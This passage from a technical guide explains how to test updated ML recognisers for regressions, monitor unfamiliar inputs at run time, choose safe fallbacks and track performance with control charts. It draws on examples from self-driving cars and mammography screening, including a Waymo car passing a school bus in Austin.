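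The results also show why a customer shouldn't test only the parts that a supplier has updated. The paper lists eight organ models that changed in the upgrade. The jawbone was not among them, but its outlines still changed measurably. The change was an improvement, and its cause may lie elsewhere in the software. A hospital that retested only the eight listed models would have missed it.

### Statistical traps

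A regression in a small slice may not reach statistical significance because too few cases change. Suppose the new version misses five night-time pedestrians that the old version detected, and detects none that the old version missed. If the versions were equally good, the chance of five changes in the same direction would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%, so the result misses the usual 5% standard. Six new misses and no new detections would meet it. A team that acts only on statistically significant results would ignore the five missed pedestrians, so it needs to examine individual losses as well.

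Testing many slices makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent slices and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Barati and colleagues compared 27 organs in the three regions approved for clinical use, with three measures for each. About four of these 81 tests would look significant by chance. The study found more than that, so some of the changes are probably real. Others may be noise, such as a slight improvement in the right lung alongside a slight deterioration in the left.

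Dividing the 5% level by the number of slices prevents most false alarms but makes real regressions harder to detect. With 20 slices, a slice with no gains would need ten losses instead of six to be flagged. A better compromise is to choose a few critical slices in advance, give each a firm limit and treat the others as prompts for investigation. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* similarly calls a newly failing test "a signal to inspect, not proof of a fault".

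Retraining alone can cause many flips, as the disagreements among D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers suggest. Yan and colleagues trained two copies of a large image classifier with different random seeds. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. If a developer adds new training data and finds 5% negative flips, the new data may not be responsible. Retraining the old version with another random seed gives a baseline for the negative flip rate from retraining alone.

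That baseline helps the developer understand what caused the losses, but it doesn't make them acceptable. The organisation will install one set of weights, and a pedestrian the system misses with those weights is in danger whether the data or the random seed caused the miss.

Test sets also become outdated. Testing on Grampian's images from before the machine upgrade could not have shown how well an AI would work afterwards. To limit this problem and the effect of repeatedly using the same cases to choose between versions, the team can add recent cases every year and keep part of the test set sealed until the final decision. It should run both versions on the new cases, because comparing the new version's score on them with the old version's score on older cases wouldn't be fair.

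To compare two versions on new cases, an expert needs to label only the cases where they disagree, because a case where both give the same answer is neither a gain nor a loss. If the versions disagree on 2% of 100,000 unlabelled images from a silent trial, 2,000 labels are enough to count every gain and loss. This shows what the update changed but doesn't measure either version's accuracy, since both may be wrong on some of the other 98,000 images.

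Nothing has reliably replaced those labels. Yan and colleagues found that images with negative flips tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many other images. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined measures such as confidence and the shift in a model's outputs between versions, and found no universal predictor of which samples would regress. *RiskBlend* (2026) only ranks test cases, combining several signals so that testers who can't check everything find more of the regressions early.

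### Replay and closed-loop simulation

A car developer can test a new version by replaying recorded drives. Replay is cheap, uses real sensor data, and gives both versions exactly the same images. It works well for checking recognition, such as whether the new version still detects a particular pedestrian.

In any test on recorded drives, the images stop matching what the car's cameras would capture once the new version acts differently from the driver. If the new version starts to brake one second earlier than the driver did, at 6 metres per second squared, after that second the real car would be 3 metres further back than in the recording and travelling 6 metres per second more slowly.

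Closed-loop simulation calculates each new image from the car's own actions, so it can reveal faults that the system causes itself. For example, when a car brakes for a pedestrian, its front end may dip and point the camera slightly downwards. If the detector then loses the pedestrian, the car releases the brakes, the front rises, the detector finds the pedestrian again, and the car brakes again. A recording of a driver who stopped smoothly contains no such dip, so both the old and new versions could pass a replay of it. A silent trial has the same weakness because the new version doesn't control the car.

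Waymo's school-bus fault, in which stopped cars moved off too early, also needs a closed-loop test. Replay might show the first wrong command if testers checked the commands as well as the detections, but it couldn't show whether the car would have stopped again a moment later.

Closed-loop simulation is weak in that a model generates both the images and the behaviour of other road users. A simulated camera may be cleaner than a real one, and simulated drivers may give way more readily than real ones. The developer therefore needs both methods, followed by tests with a real car on a closed track.

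The two versions can't receive identical images in a closed loop, so the developer compares outcomes for each scenario, such as whether a collision occurred. If the simulator includes random events, the developer should run each scenario several times and keep every result. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* warns that a test's summary can stay the same even if the model regressed under one setting and improved under another.

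### Training a new version to keep the old successes

Developers can train the new model in ways that reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues used a form of distillation, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. Ordinary distillation also copies the old model's errors, so their variant, focal distillation, gives six times as much weight to imitation on images that the old model got right. They also tried ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. The table shows results for a small network retrained on the same photographs.

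| Training method | Error, old version | Error, new version | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Focal distillation | 30.2% | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 26.1% | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Ensembles gave the lowest negative flip rate, but they need 16 times the computation in use, too much for many devices. Focal distillation adds no computation in use, but it made the new model slightly less accurate, and its results depended on the weighting. When the team increased the extra weight from five to 20, the negative flip rate rose to 6.9%.

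Fine-tuning both versions from the same pretrained model did not solve the problem either. On photographs of plants and animals, the negative flip rate was still 7.8%. Focal distillation reduced it to 2.7%.

Regressions are harder to prevent when the new version adds classes. A car developer might add electric scooters to a detector that already knows pedestrians and bicycles, and the new version may then misclassify as scooters some people whom the old version classified correctly. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of classes from 500 to 1,000, the negative flip rate on the original classes was 8.1%, and focal distillation reduced it only to about 7%.

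*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that did better on this problem by adding a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes during training. The network then has to separate the old classes more clearly to get them right, and removing the bonus after training leaves those classes with a safety margin. The network also learns from two teachers, the old model and a separate new one, to keep it accurate on the new classes. On ImageNet, the method reduced the negative flip rate from 9.2% to about 6%, and one version did so without increasing the overall error.

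Later papers extend the idea to other kinds of loss. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) deals with inputs altered by an attacker. An updated model may still classify the original image correctly but fail on an altered version that the old model could handle. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lets the model decline a question and limits how many previously correct answers it may lose as a result.

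These methods reduce the number of flips that testers have to examine, but they can't replace the test. They can also pass on the old model's shortcuts. If an old pneumonia model was right because it recognised a hospital's metal token, a new model trained to imitate it may learn to do the same. Some negative flips could even indicate that the new version has stopped relying on a shortcut, which is another reason to examine them before deciding what they mean.

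### When users have learned the old version's mistakes

People who work with a recogniser learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital and has learned to trust it for elderly patients. A new version raises accuracy from 95% to 98% but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now follow wrong advice that the old version would not have given.

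The team tested this effect with online workers, who played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. A worker gained 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and earned nothing for working out the answer without Marvin. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

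Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. The workers' results improved if the update introduced no new kinds of error. Workers whose update did introduce them earned less than workers who got no update at all, because they first had to discover the new errors.

Online workers playing a simple game differ from radiologists, and real systems rarely fail according to a rule as simple as "blue squares". But the workers learned the outcome after every decision, whereas a radiologist may wait two years to learn that a mammogram showed a cancer, and could take much longer to notice that an update has changed the AI's errors.

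Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that remain correct:

compatibility = 1 − negative flip rate / old accuracy.

Compatibility is 631/642, or 98.3%, for the Norwegian cancers found at screening, but it can be far lower. When the team retrained a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital on 5,000 patients instead of 200, its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility was only 40%. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

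*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts this trade-off to each user. The benefit varied widely between users, and an organisation would have to test and record a separate configuration for each person. A simpler measure is to show users examples of the lost cases before the update and tell them which kinds of answer now need more checking.

### Staged release and rollback

A version that passes these tests can still fail in ways nobody anticipated. A staged release installs it on a few units first, and on more only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, each car drives 15 hours a day, and the company needs five days to notice the fault and withdraw the version.

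| | 50 cars | 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Driving hours per day | 750 | 15,000 |
| Expected events in five days | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| Time for a 95% chance of at least one event | 40 days | 2 days |

The small release limits the harm, but a rare fault takes much longer to appear. A first week without failures in 50 cars is almost no evidence that a fault this rare is absent, so the company should base the length of each stage on the number of driving hours needed to detect one. It should also choose the cars at random and keep the old version running on similar cars in the same city, because it could otherwise mistake the effects of a week of bad weather for a regression.

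Rollback means returning to the previous version. The company should decide before the release what will trigger a rollback, so that nobody has to argue about it during an incident, and it should practise the procedure. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that laboratories that examine tissue samples have a rollback plan, a responsible approver and an audit trail for every update.

Some updates are hard to reverse. A face-search system stores a numerical description of each photograph, and a new model's descriptions may not match the old ones. If the police replace the descriptions of their custody photographs, they can't return to the old model without restoring or recalculating the old descriptions, so they should keep a copy until they have confirmed that the new version works well. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) studies an alternative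 for image search, in which the new model works with the stored descriptions. It treats an update as compatible only if this combination outperforms the old system, and it also counts the individual searches that used to succeed and now fail.

### Making every failure a permanent test

When a recogniser fails in service, the team should turn the failure into a test that every later version must pass. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of such tests for software that uses language models. The set covers the most important tasks and failures that users have already encountered, and it runs automatically after every relevant change. A car developer's set would include scenes such as a flooded road, heavy smoke and a school bus with its stop arm out.

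User feedback is a good source of candidate test cases. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, 33 users in Moscow gave 8,406 responses to an AI system's results and disagreed with the system in 1,745 of those responses. The radiologist may have been wrong in some of these cases, so each one needs a confirmed answer before it becomes a test.

The new version can also easily pass a test on one recorded scene for the wrong reason, particularly if the developer has trained it on that scene. The team should add variations, such as the same bus at dusk or from another angle, and keep some of them out of the training data.

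Past failures must stay separate from the random sample that the team uses to measure accuracy. The old version failed on all of them, so the new version can only match it or do better. If the team adds 100 past failures to a sample of 1,000 and the new version gets 60 of them right, those 60 gains could hide a regression on the original 1,000.

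## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in operation and falling back safely

Tests before a release cannot include every scene that a recogniser will process in service. A run-time monitor covers part of this gap by checking the recogniser's inputs, internal values or outputs during operation and raising an alarm when they suggest that the answer may be wrong. The system then switches to its fallback, such as stopping or asking a person. The most studied monitors are out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data. SMIRK's separate check on images is an OOD detector.

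### Monitors that use the recogniser's own values

The monitor that adds the least computation, almost none, raises an alarm when the confidence score drops below a limit. It can catch images that fall between two known classes, but it misses confident errors, such as those of the Air Force's missile recogniser. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested confidence and similar scores on 14 image classifiers. Limits that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of images from unfamiliar classes. The monitor can also raise a false alarm on a photograph of two familiar objects, which can get a low score because either label would be right.

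An ensemble can also serve as a monitor. Its networks, often five, have the same design but started training from different random weights, and the monitor measures how much their outputs differ. If *f*ₘ(*x*) is the output of network *m* and μ(*x*) is the average of all *M* outputs, a common measure is the variance:

*u*(*x*) = (1/*M*) × Σ (*f*ₘ(*x*) − μ(*x*))².

An ensemble can detect unfamiliar inputs by measuring how much its networks disagree. If five networks estimate a pedestrian's distance as 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 metres, the variance is 0.4. If they estimate 12, 17, 20, 25 and 31 metres, it is about 43. This method catches inputs for which the training data was consistent with several answers. D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers, for example, disagreed about twice as often on objects in unusual settings as on ordinary photographs. But if every network has learned the same shortcut,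 they will all give the same wrong answer. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) also points out the extra computation, since a car with five networks has to run all five on every image.

More training data can weaken this signal. Li and colleagues tested a related method that estimates how uncertain a network's final weights are. As they added familiar images, the uncertainty shrank and the method became worse at detecting unfamiliar classes.

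A third kind of monitor takes the distance from the training features, which engineers can also use to compare two cities, and measures it for every image in service. One popular version, the Mahalanobis distance, is

*d*(*x*)² = the smallest value, over all classes *c*, of (φ(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μ_c),

where φ(*x*) is the image's list of features, μ_c is the average list for class *c*, and Σ describes how the features vary within classes. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training features hardly vary.

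The distance can reveal an unfamiliar image even when the confidence score is high, but only if the network's features capture what makes the image unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' because training had not required the network to tell them apart. The distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

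### Monitors that use other information

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it on familiar images and set the system to raise an alarm when the reconstruction error, the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, is large. This can catch sensor damage and strange textures. However, an autoencoder may rebuild a plain but unfamiliar image well and a detailed image of a familiar street badly. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes such methods as simple and easy to interpret, but says they work poorly with noisy data and with inputs that contain many values.

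Another option is to compare sensors. Suppose a camera places a pedestrian at 20 metres with a typical error of 1 metre, and a radar places the same pedestrian at 26 metres with a typical error of 0.5 metres. If the errors are independent, the two readings should typically differ by √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.1 metres. A difference of 6 metres is more than five times that and should raise an alarm. The comparison catches a broken or misaligned sensor, but it doesn't show which one is wrong, and it fails when heavy rain degrades both. A backup sensor also doesn't help with every unfamiliar scene. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer that must then detect people in winter clothes. A second camera would capture the same unfamiliar clothes.

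A second recogniser can check the first one's answers on the same image. For each object a detector reports, *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) prompts a large general model to find objects of the class the detector assigned. If the general model finds none in that place, the method treats the object as unfamiliar. In one published failure, the general model overlooked a real chair, so the check rejected a correct detection. The method checks only objects the detector reports, so it can't reveal a pedestrian the detector missed.

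Direct checks compare measured conditions with the limits of the operational design domain. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets out measurable conditions for a self-parking car. For example, rain counts as heavy above 0.77 centimetres an hour, and fog is in the worst grade when visibility is below 60 metres. Engineers can inspect and test such rules far more easily than a neural network, but the rules miss conditions that nobody listed and errors that occur in permitted conditions.

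People also need to check limits learned from data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used results from simulated drives to refine their limits automatically. In their published example, one rule forbids speeds above about 44 km/h in certain light, fog and sun conditions. Another permits speeds above about 57 km/h in the same conditions if rain stays below a limit, so the two rules contradict each other at 60 km/h on a dry day.

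### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that monitors should be judged by how well they stop wrong outputs. Many researchers have instead judged them by how well they separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would let through familiar inputs that the recognition system gets wrong, and would needlessly reject unfamiliar inputs that the system gets right.

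They also object that nobody can say exactly where "unfamiliar" begins. One of their networks was 93.7% accurate on a set of small photographs. When they brightened the photographs in steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. A detector that treated the first step as unfamiliar would reject about four right answers for every wrong one. It is much clearer whether an output is wrong, and researchers can check this on any labelled dataset.

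The team measured the difference by simulating a perfect OOD detector, using the known source of each image. They tested it with two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It missed a larger share when the images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker.

The share could be much larger in service, where unfamiliar inputs may be rare. Let *u* be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, *e*₁ the error rate on those and *e*₀ the error rate on familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector catches this share of all errors:

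*u* × *e*₁ / [*u* × *e*₁ + (1 − *u*) × *e*₀].

Suppose the recogniser is wrong on every unfamiliar input and on 5% of familiar ones. A detector that flags all the unfamiliar inputs and none of the familiar ones catches 95% of the errors in a benchmark where half of the images are unfamiliar, but only 17% on a road where 1% are unfamiliar.

Guérin and colleagues also found that a comparison of six real monitors came out differently when they scored the monitors on catching the recogniser's errors instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier how many of the recogniser's errors the monitor catches. That figure applies to only one version of the recogniser. Retraining changes the errors, so the monitor needs retesting each time.

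Later work mostly supports this argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did worse at detecting failures.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, accept the goal of finding unfamiliar inputs but argue that existing methods measure something else, such as doubt between known classes, and that the usual improvements don't solve this. Even with features from the largest pretrained network they tested, any detector would still have over 5% error on a hard benchmark. Training a network to be uncertain about examples of unfamiliar objects improved detection on most of their tests, but it made the network over 10% less accurate on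 altered images of the classes it was trained to recognize. Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when the new objects resembled the examples in that class.

The best argument for OOD detection comes from safety engineering. In their review of its use in safety assurance, Hodge and colleagues note that the claims in a safety case apply only to a stated domain. Once a car leaves that domain, the claims no longer apply, even if the next few outputs are correct. An alarm on an unfamiliar image is therefore useful even when the system classifies it correctly, because it warns that the safety evidence does not cover the current conditions.

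Their traffic-sign example shows why one monitor isn't enough. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, and a check on the car's location would rule it out. A rare European sign is inside the domain but scarce in the training data, so an OOD detector might flag it. The network may also have failed to learn a third sign because of how the developers set up the training. That sign can look familiar, so only a monitor that predicts errors has a good chance of catching the mistake.

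### Predicting the errors directly

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) trains a monitor to predict whether a detector has missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those that DINO, a general-purpose vision network, produces for the same image. Training moves the two sets of features closer together for images in which the detector found everyone, and further apart for images in which it missed somebody. In operation, a large difference raises an alarm.

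On 2,693 test photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. The team set the monitor to reject about 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people. When three out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, set the same way, were each used in place of the monitor, the detector found 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the accepted images.

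The monitor removes images in which the system has probably missed somebody. It doesn't find the people who were missed, so its value depends on what the system does with the removed images. The comparison with the OOD detectors also favours the monitor, because it learned from labelled failures and they did not. But a monitor that learned from the same labels and used only DINO's description reached 69.1%, so the labels explain only part of the gain.

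The benefit was much smaller on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unusual kinds of image, including sketches and tattoos, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. A developer who trains such a monitor on failures from a dry city can't assume it will predict failures in a snowy one.

Combining monitors helps, but it has a major drawback. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and angle against the permitted approach. The second compared four properties of the image, such as brightness, with their usual range in training. The third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections. An image counted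 as dangerous if the network missed the runway, drew its box too inaccurately or reported a false runway. The first four columns show the results on 2,212 simulated images, as shares of all images. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Monitor | Dangerous images rejected | Dangerous images accepted | Safe images rejected | Dangerous images that random rejection would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
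| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together the monitors roughly halved the number of dangerous images that got through, but they rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have done nearly as well, and only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than random rejection. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the position check, which is meant to reject images from outside the permitted approach whether or not the network handles them correctly.

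The ranking of the monitors changed when the team damaged the images. With the strongest artificial noise, 81.6% of images were dangerous. The monitor of image properties rejected all of these, while the monitor of internal values rejected dangerous images amounting to only 4.7% of the total. But with mild noise, the monitor of image properties rejected nearly every image, including the 68% that the network handled correctly. Dario and colleagues used deliberately simple monitors, but they conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

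### Ten frames a second

A false-alarm rate that seems low can still make a monitor useless on live video. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, it produces 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. At the 5% rate that Zimmermann and colleagues allowed, it would produce 1,800 an hour. A hospital that screens 40,000 women a year could accept a 1% rate, because its staff would have to read only about eight extra cases a week without the AI.

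A common remedy is to act only after several flagged frames in a row. If false alarms in different frames were independent, the chance of *k* in a row would be 0.01ᵏ, and three in a row would occur about once in 28 hours. But successive frames show almost the same scene, so a strange advertisement that triggers the monitor in one frame will probably trigger it in the next.

The table compares the two cases and counts each unbroken run of flagged frames as one alarm. The monitor flags 1% of ordinary frames in both. In the correlated case, a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The last two columns show the downside of waiting when there is a real problem, assuming the monitor then has an independent 80% chance of flagging each frame.

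| Flagged frames required | False alarms per hour, independent | False alarms per hour, correlated | Average wait for a real alarm | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 36 | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| 2 | 3.6 | 32 | 0.3 s | 4 m |
| 3 | 0.04 | 29 | 0.5 s | 7 m |
| 5 | almost none | 24 | 1.0 s | 14 m |

Waiting for three flags removes nearly all false alarms if frames are independent, but only about a fifth if they are correlated. Either way, the car travels an extra 5 metres before it reacts. This delay counts towards *t*₁, the time needed to notice a problem, so a longer wait leaves less time to reach safety.

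Requiring agreement between different kinds of evidence may work better than requiring more frames. *PREFAIL* (2026), a paper on robots that lift and place objects, describes a method that raises an alarm only when two scores pass their limits over a short period. One score measures how unfamiliar the scene is, and the other measures how widely the robot's possible next actions vary. The paper reports that existing OOD-based detectors tend to flag failures too early in a task. Using two scores helps only if their errors have different causes, which the team has to check on its own recordings.

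The team should choose the monitor's alarm limit based on how many needless stops it can accept. At 10 frames per second, one false alarm in 100 hours is one in 3.6 million frames. Because frames are correlated, the team should test this rate by counting hours rather than frames. By the same reasoning as for missed targets, about 300 hours of varied driving without a false alarm would support the claim that the rate is below one in 100 hours. The team should fix the limit before those hours begin, and test separately how many real errors the monitor catches at that limit.

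### Choosing a fallback

An alarm makes a system safer only if the fallback is safer than carrying on. No single fallback is safe everywhere.

| Fallback | When it helps | When it is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The hazard is some way ahead, and a closer view may settle the matter | The car keeps moving towards something it can't cross, or fast traffic is close behind |
| Stop | The car can wait where it is | It stops on a railway crossing, in rising water or in the path of a fire engine |
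| Hand over to a person on board | The person is alert and has time to understand the scene | The person has stopped paying attention, or the hazard is seconds away |
| Ask a remote person | The car is already safe and can wait for an answer | The connection fails, the video hides something important, or the answer is wrong |
| Refuse to give a result | Someone else can do the task in time | Nobody notices the refusal, or staff take "no result" to mean "nothing found" |

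A Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater, slowed down and drove in. Slowing down was the wrong response, and stopping is no safer once the water is rising around the car. A landing aircraft can't stop, so its fallback has to be finding the runway another way or abandoning the landing.

Handing control to the driver may take longer than the situation allows. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take control, a car at 100 km/h travels about 140 metres in that time. A system that relies on the driver has to raise the alarm that much earlier, which usually means more false alarms, and drivers then learn to ignore the real ones.

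In medicine, refusing to classify a case seems the safest choice as long as a doctor is available to take it over. A screening programme that has replaced its second reader with AI therefore needs enough spare readers for days when a scanner upgrade makes the AI refuse half its cases. A missile battery that holds fire when it can't classify an object avoids shooting down a friendly aircraft, but it doesn't protect the people below if the object is a missile.

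The right fallback also depends on the reason for the alarm. If a camera is dirty, the car may be able to continue slowly with its other sensors. Ferreira and colleagues warn that if the car meets a kind of object that its recogniser has no class for, the response shouldn't depend on getting a better classification later, because none of the recogniser's classes is correct. The car can still keep its distance from a solid object without identifying it.

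A gradual response avoids some of the harm of a sudden one. Yun and Azizan note that switching to a separate fallback controller can come too late, and propose widening the safety margin as uncertainty rises. For a single distance, their method works like this:

1. On labelled data from familiar conditions, divide each error in the estimated distance by the uncertainty score for that image.
2. Remove cases with unusual uncertainty scores, then keep the largest ratio, *r*.
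3. In use, keep an extra margin of *r* × *u*(*x*), where *u*(*x*) is the uncertainty score for the current image.

If *r* is 2 metres per unit of uncertainty, a score of 0.1 adds 20 centimetres and a score of 0.8 adds 1.6 metres. In simulation, the method kept a small race car and a four-legged robot safe in conditions unlike their training data. But *r* comes from familiar conditions, where the same score may correspond to smaller errors than in unfamiliar ones. If all the networks in an ensemble give the same wrong distance, the margin hardly grows.

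The system also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. If a car resumes at the first frame without an alarm, it may brake and accelerate several times within a few seconds. To prevent this, the system should wait longer without an alarm before resuming than it waits during an alarm before falling back. It should log each alarm with the configuration, the image and the action taken, so that staff can later judge whether the alarm was right and look for trends over weeks.

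### A remote agent's wrong answer in Austin

A person who answers a car's queries becomes part of the recogniser and can make the same kinds of errors. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin after a remote agent answered its query incorrectly. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the incident.

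At about 7:55 a.m., the bus was picking up pupils on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The weather was clear. The Waymo, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

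The NTSB released this account on 3 March 2026, while its investigation was still open, and said the details could change. The agency did not say why the agent gave that answer. The incident came eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the correction from its 2025 school-bus recall, but this time the car waited for a person's answer before it moved.

The question may have contributed to the problem because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could have meant either that it wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking the two questions separately would show which part the agent disputed and let the car compare each answer with its own detections.

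How far the car should trust a "No" depends on how strong its own evidence was. Suppose agents answer 2% of such questions wrongly, in either direction, and the car's software gives a 90% probability that the signals are active. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a "No" is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

With these invented figures, an agent who is right 98% of the time can still leave about a one-in-six chance that children are crossing. A second "No" from an independent agent would reduce that chance to about 0.4%. The reduction would be smaller if both agents watched the same unclear video.

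Passing a bus whose signals are on is also a much worse error than waiting for one whose signals are off, because the car may hit a child rather than just delay traffic. The car was already stopped, so the safer design would keep it there until the stop arms retracted or the bus drove off, and would require more than one person's "No" to override a strong detection.

A company can test its agents much as it tests a network, by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work. It can calculate how many scenes it needs in the same way as for missed targets. The test should use the same video quality, time pressure and wording as the live service, because changing any of these could change the agents' answers.

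## Monitoring performance in service and restricting or withdrawing a system

A run-time monitor checks one input at a time, so it can't detect that the share of cancers a recogniser misses has risen from 10% to 20%. Detecting that requires records of many cases, collected over weeks or months. The organisation also needs to decide in advance what it will do if those records show that performance has worsened.

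### Fast signals and conclusive ones

| Signal | Usual delay | What a change in it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input statistics, such as image brightness | Minutes to days | The images have changed | Whether accuracy has changed |
| Output rates, such as the call-back rate | Days to weeks | The scores or the cases have changed | Which of the two |
| Disagreement with human readers | Days to weeks | The recogniser or the readers have changed | Who is right |
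| Complaints | Hours to months | The system may have failed at least once | How often it fails |
| Incident reports | Hours to months | How a particular failure happened | How often it fails |
| Confirmed outcomes | Weeks to years | Accuracy has changed | Whether the current version is affected |

An organisation needs several signals because the quickest are weak evidence about accuracy and the one that measures accuracy directly is the slowest. It can use the quick signals to decide when to look more closely.

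Disagreement between the AI and human readers is a useful measure of the AI's performance only if the readers decide before they see its answer. If they see it first and begin to follow it, disagreement falls even while the AI gets worse. A hospital can avoid this by having someone read a random sample of cases without the AI.

Complaints can reveal a failure that nobody thought to measure. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a Bay Area couple's account of a Waymo that sped through a construction zone with police following it. But the Waymos that drove into floodwater in San Antonio and passed a school bus in Austin were empty, so no passenger could complain.

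### A control chart for 1,000 screenings a week

A control chart plots a figure over time between two limits that chance alone would rarely exceed. For a share *p* measured on *n* cases, the usual limits lie three standard deviations either side of the normal value:

*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 women a week and its AI normally calls back 5% of them. The standard deviation of the weekly rate is 0.69 percentage points, so control limits three standard deviations either side of 5% are 2.9% and 7.1%. If a scanner upgrade tripled the rate to 15%, the first week's figure would almost certainly exceed the upper limit. With 200 women a day, a daily chart would have an upper limit of 9.6% and about a 98% chance of showing the change on the first day.

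The lower limit matters just as much, because an upgrade that lowers the scores also lowers the call-back rate.

Each machine also needs its own chart. Suppose the programme has five machines that each screen 200 women a week, and the rate triples on only one of them. The overall rate rises to 7.0%, just under the limit, so the overall chart would miss the problem in about half the weeks. The affected machine's chart would have about a 98% chance of showing it in the first week. However, adding charts increases false alarms, from about one in seven years with one chart to about one a year with six charts together.

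These limits assume that the rate varies only by chance, but it also varies with the mix of women who attend. If the mix adds variation with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the upper limit should be 8.6%. The programme can estimate this extra variation from a year of its own records.

Weekly limits are poor at detecting small, lasting changes. If the rate rose to 6%, the chart would take 12 weeks on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum chart is faster because it combines evidence from successive weeks. Each week, staff add the number of call-backs minus 55 to a running total, which they reset to zero whenever it becomes negative. The figure 55 is halfway between the 50 call-backs expected at 5% and the 60 expected at 6%. Raising an alarm when the total exceeds 23 would detect the same rise in about five weeks, with roughly as few false alarms as the weekly limits.

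### Waiting for the cancers

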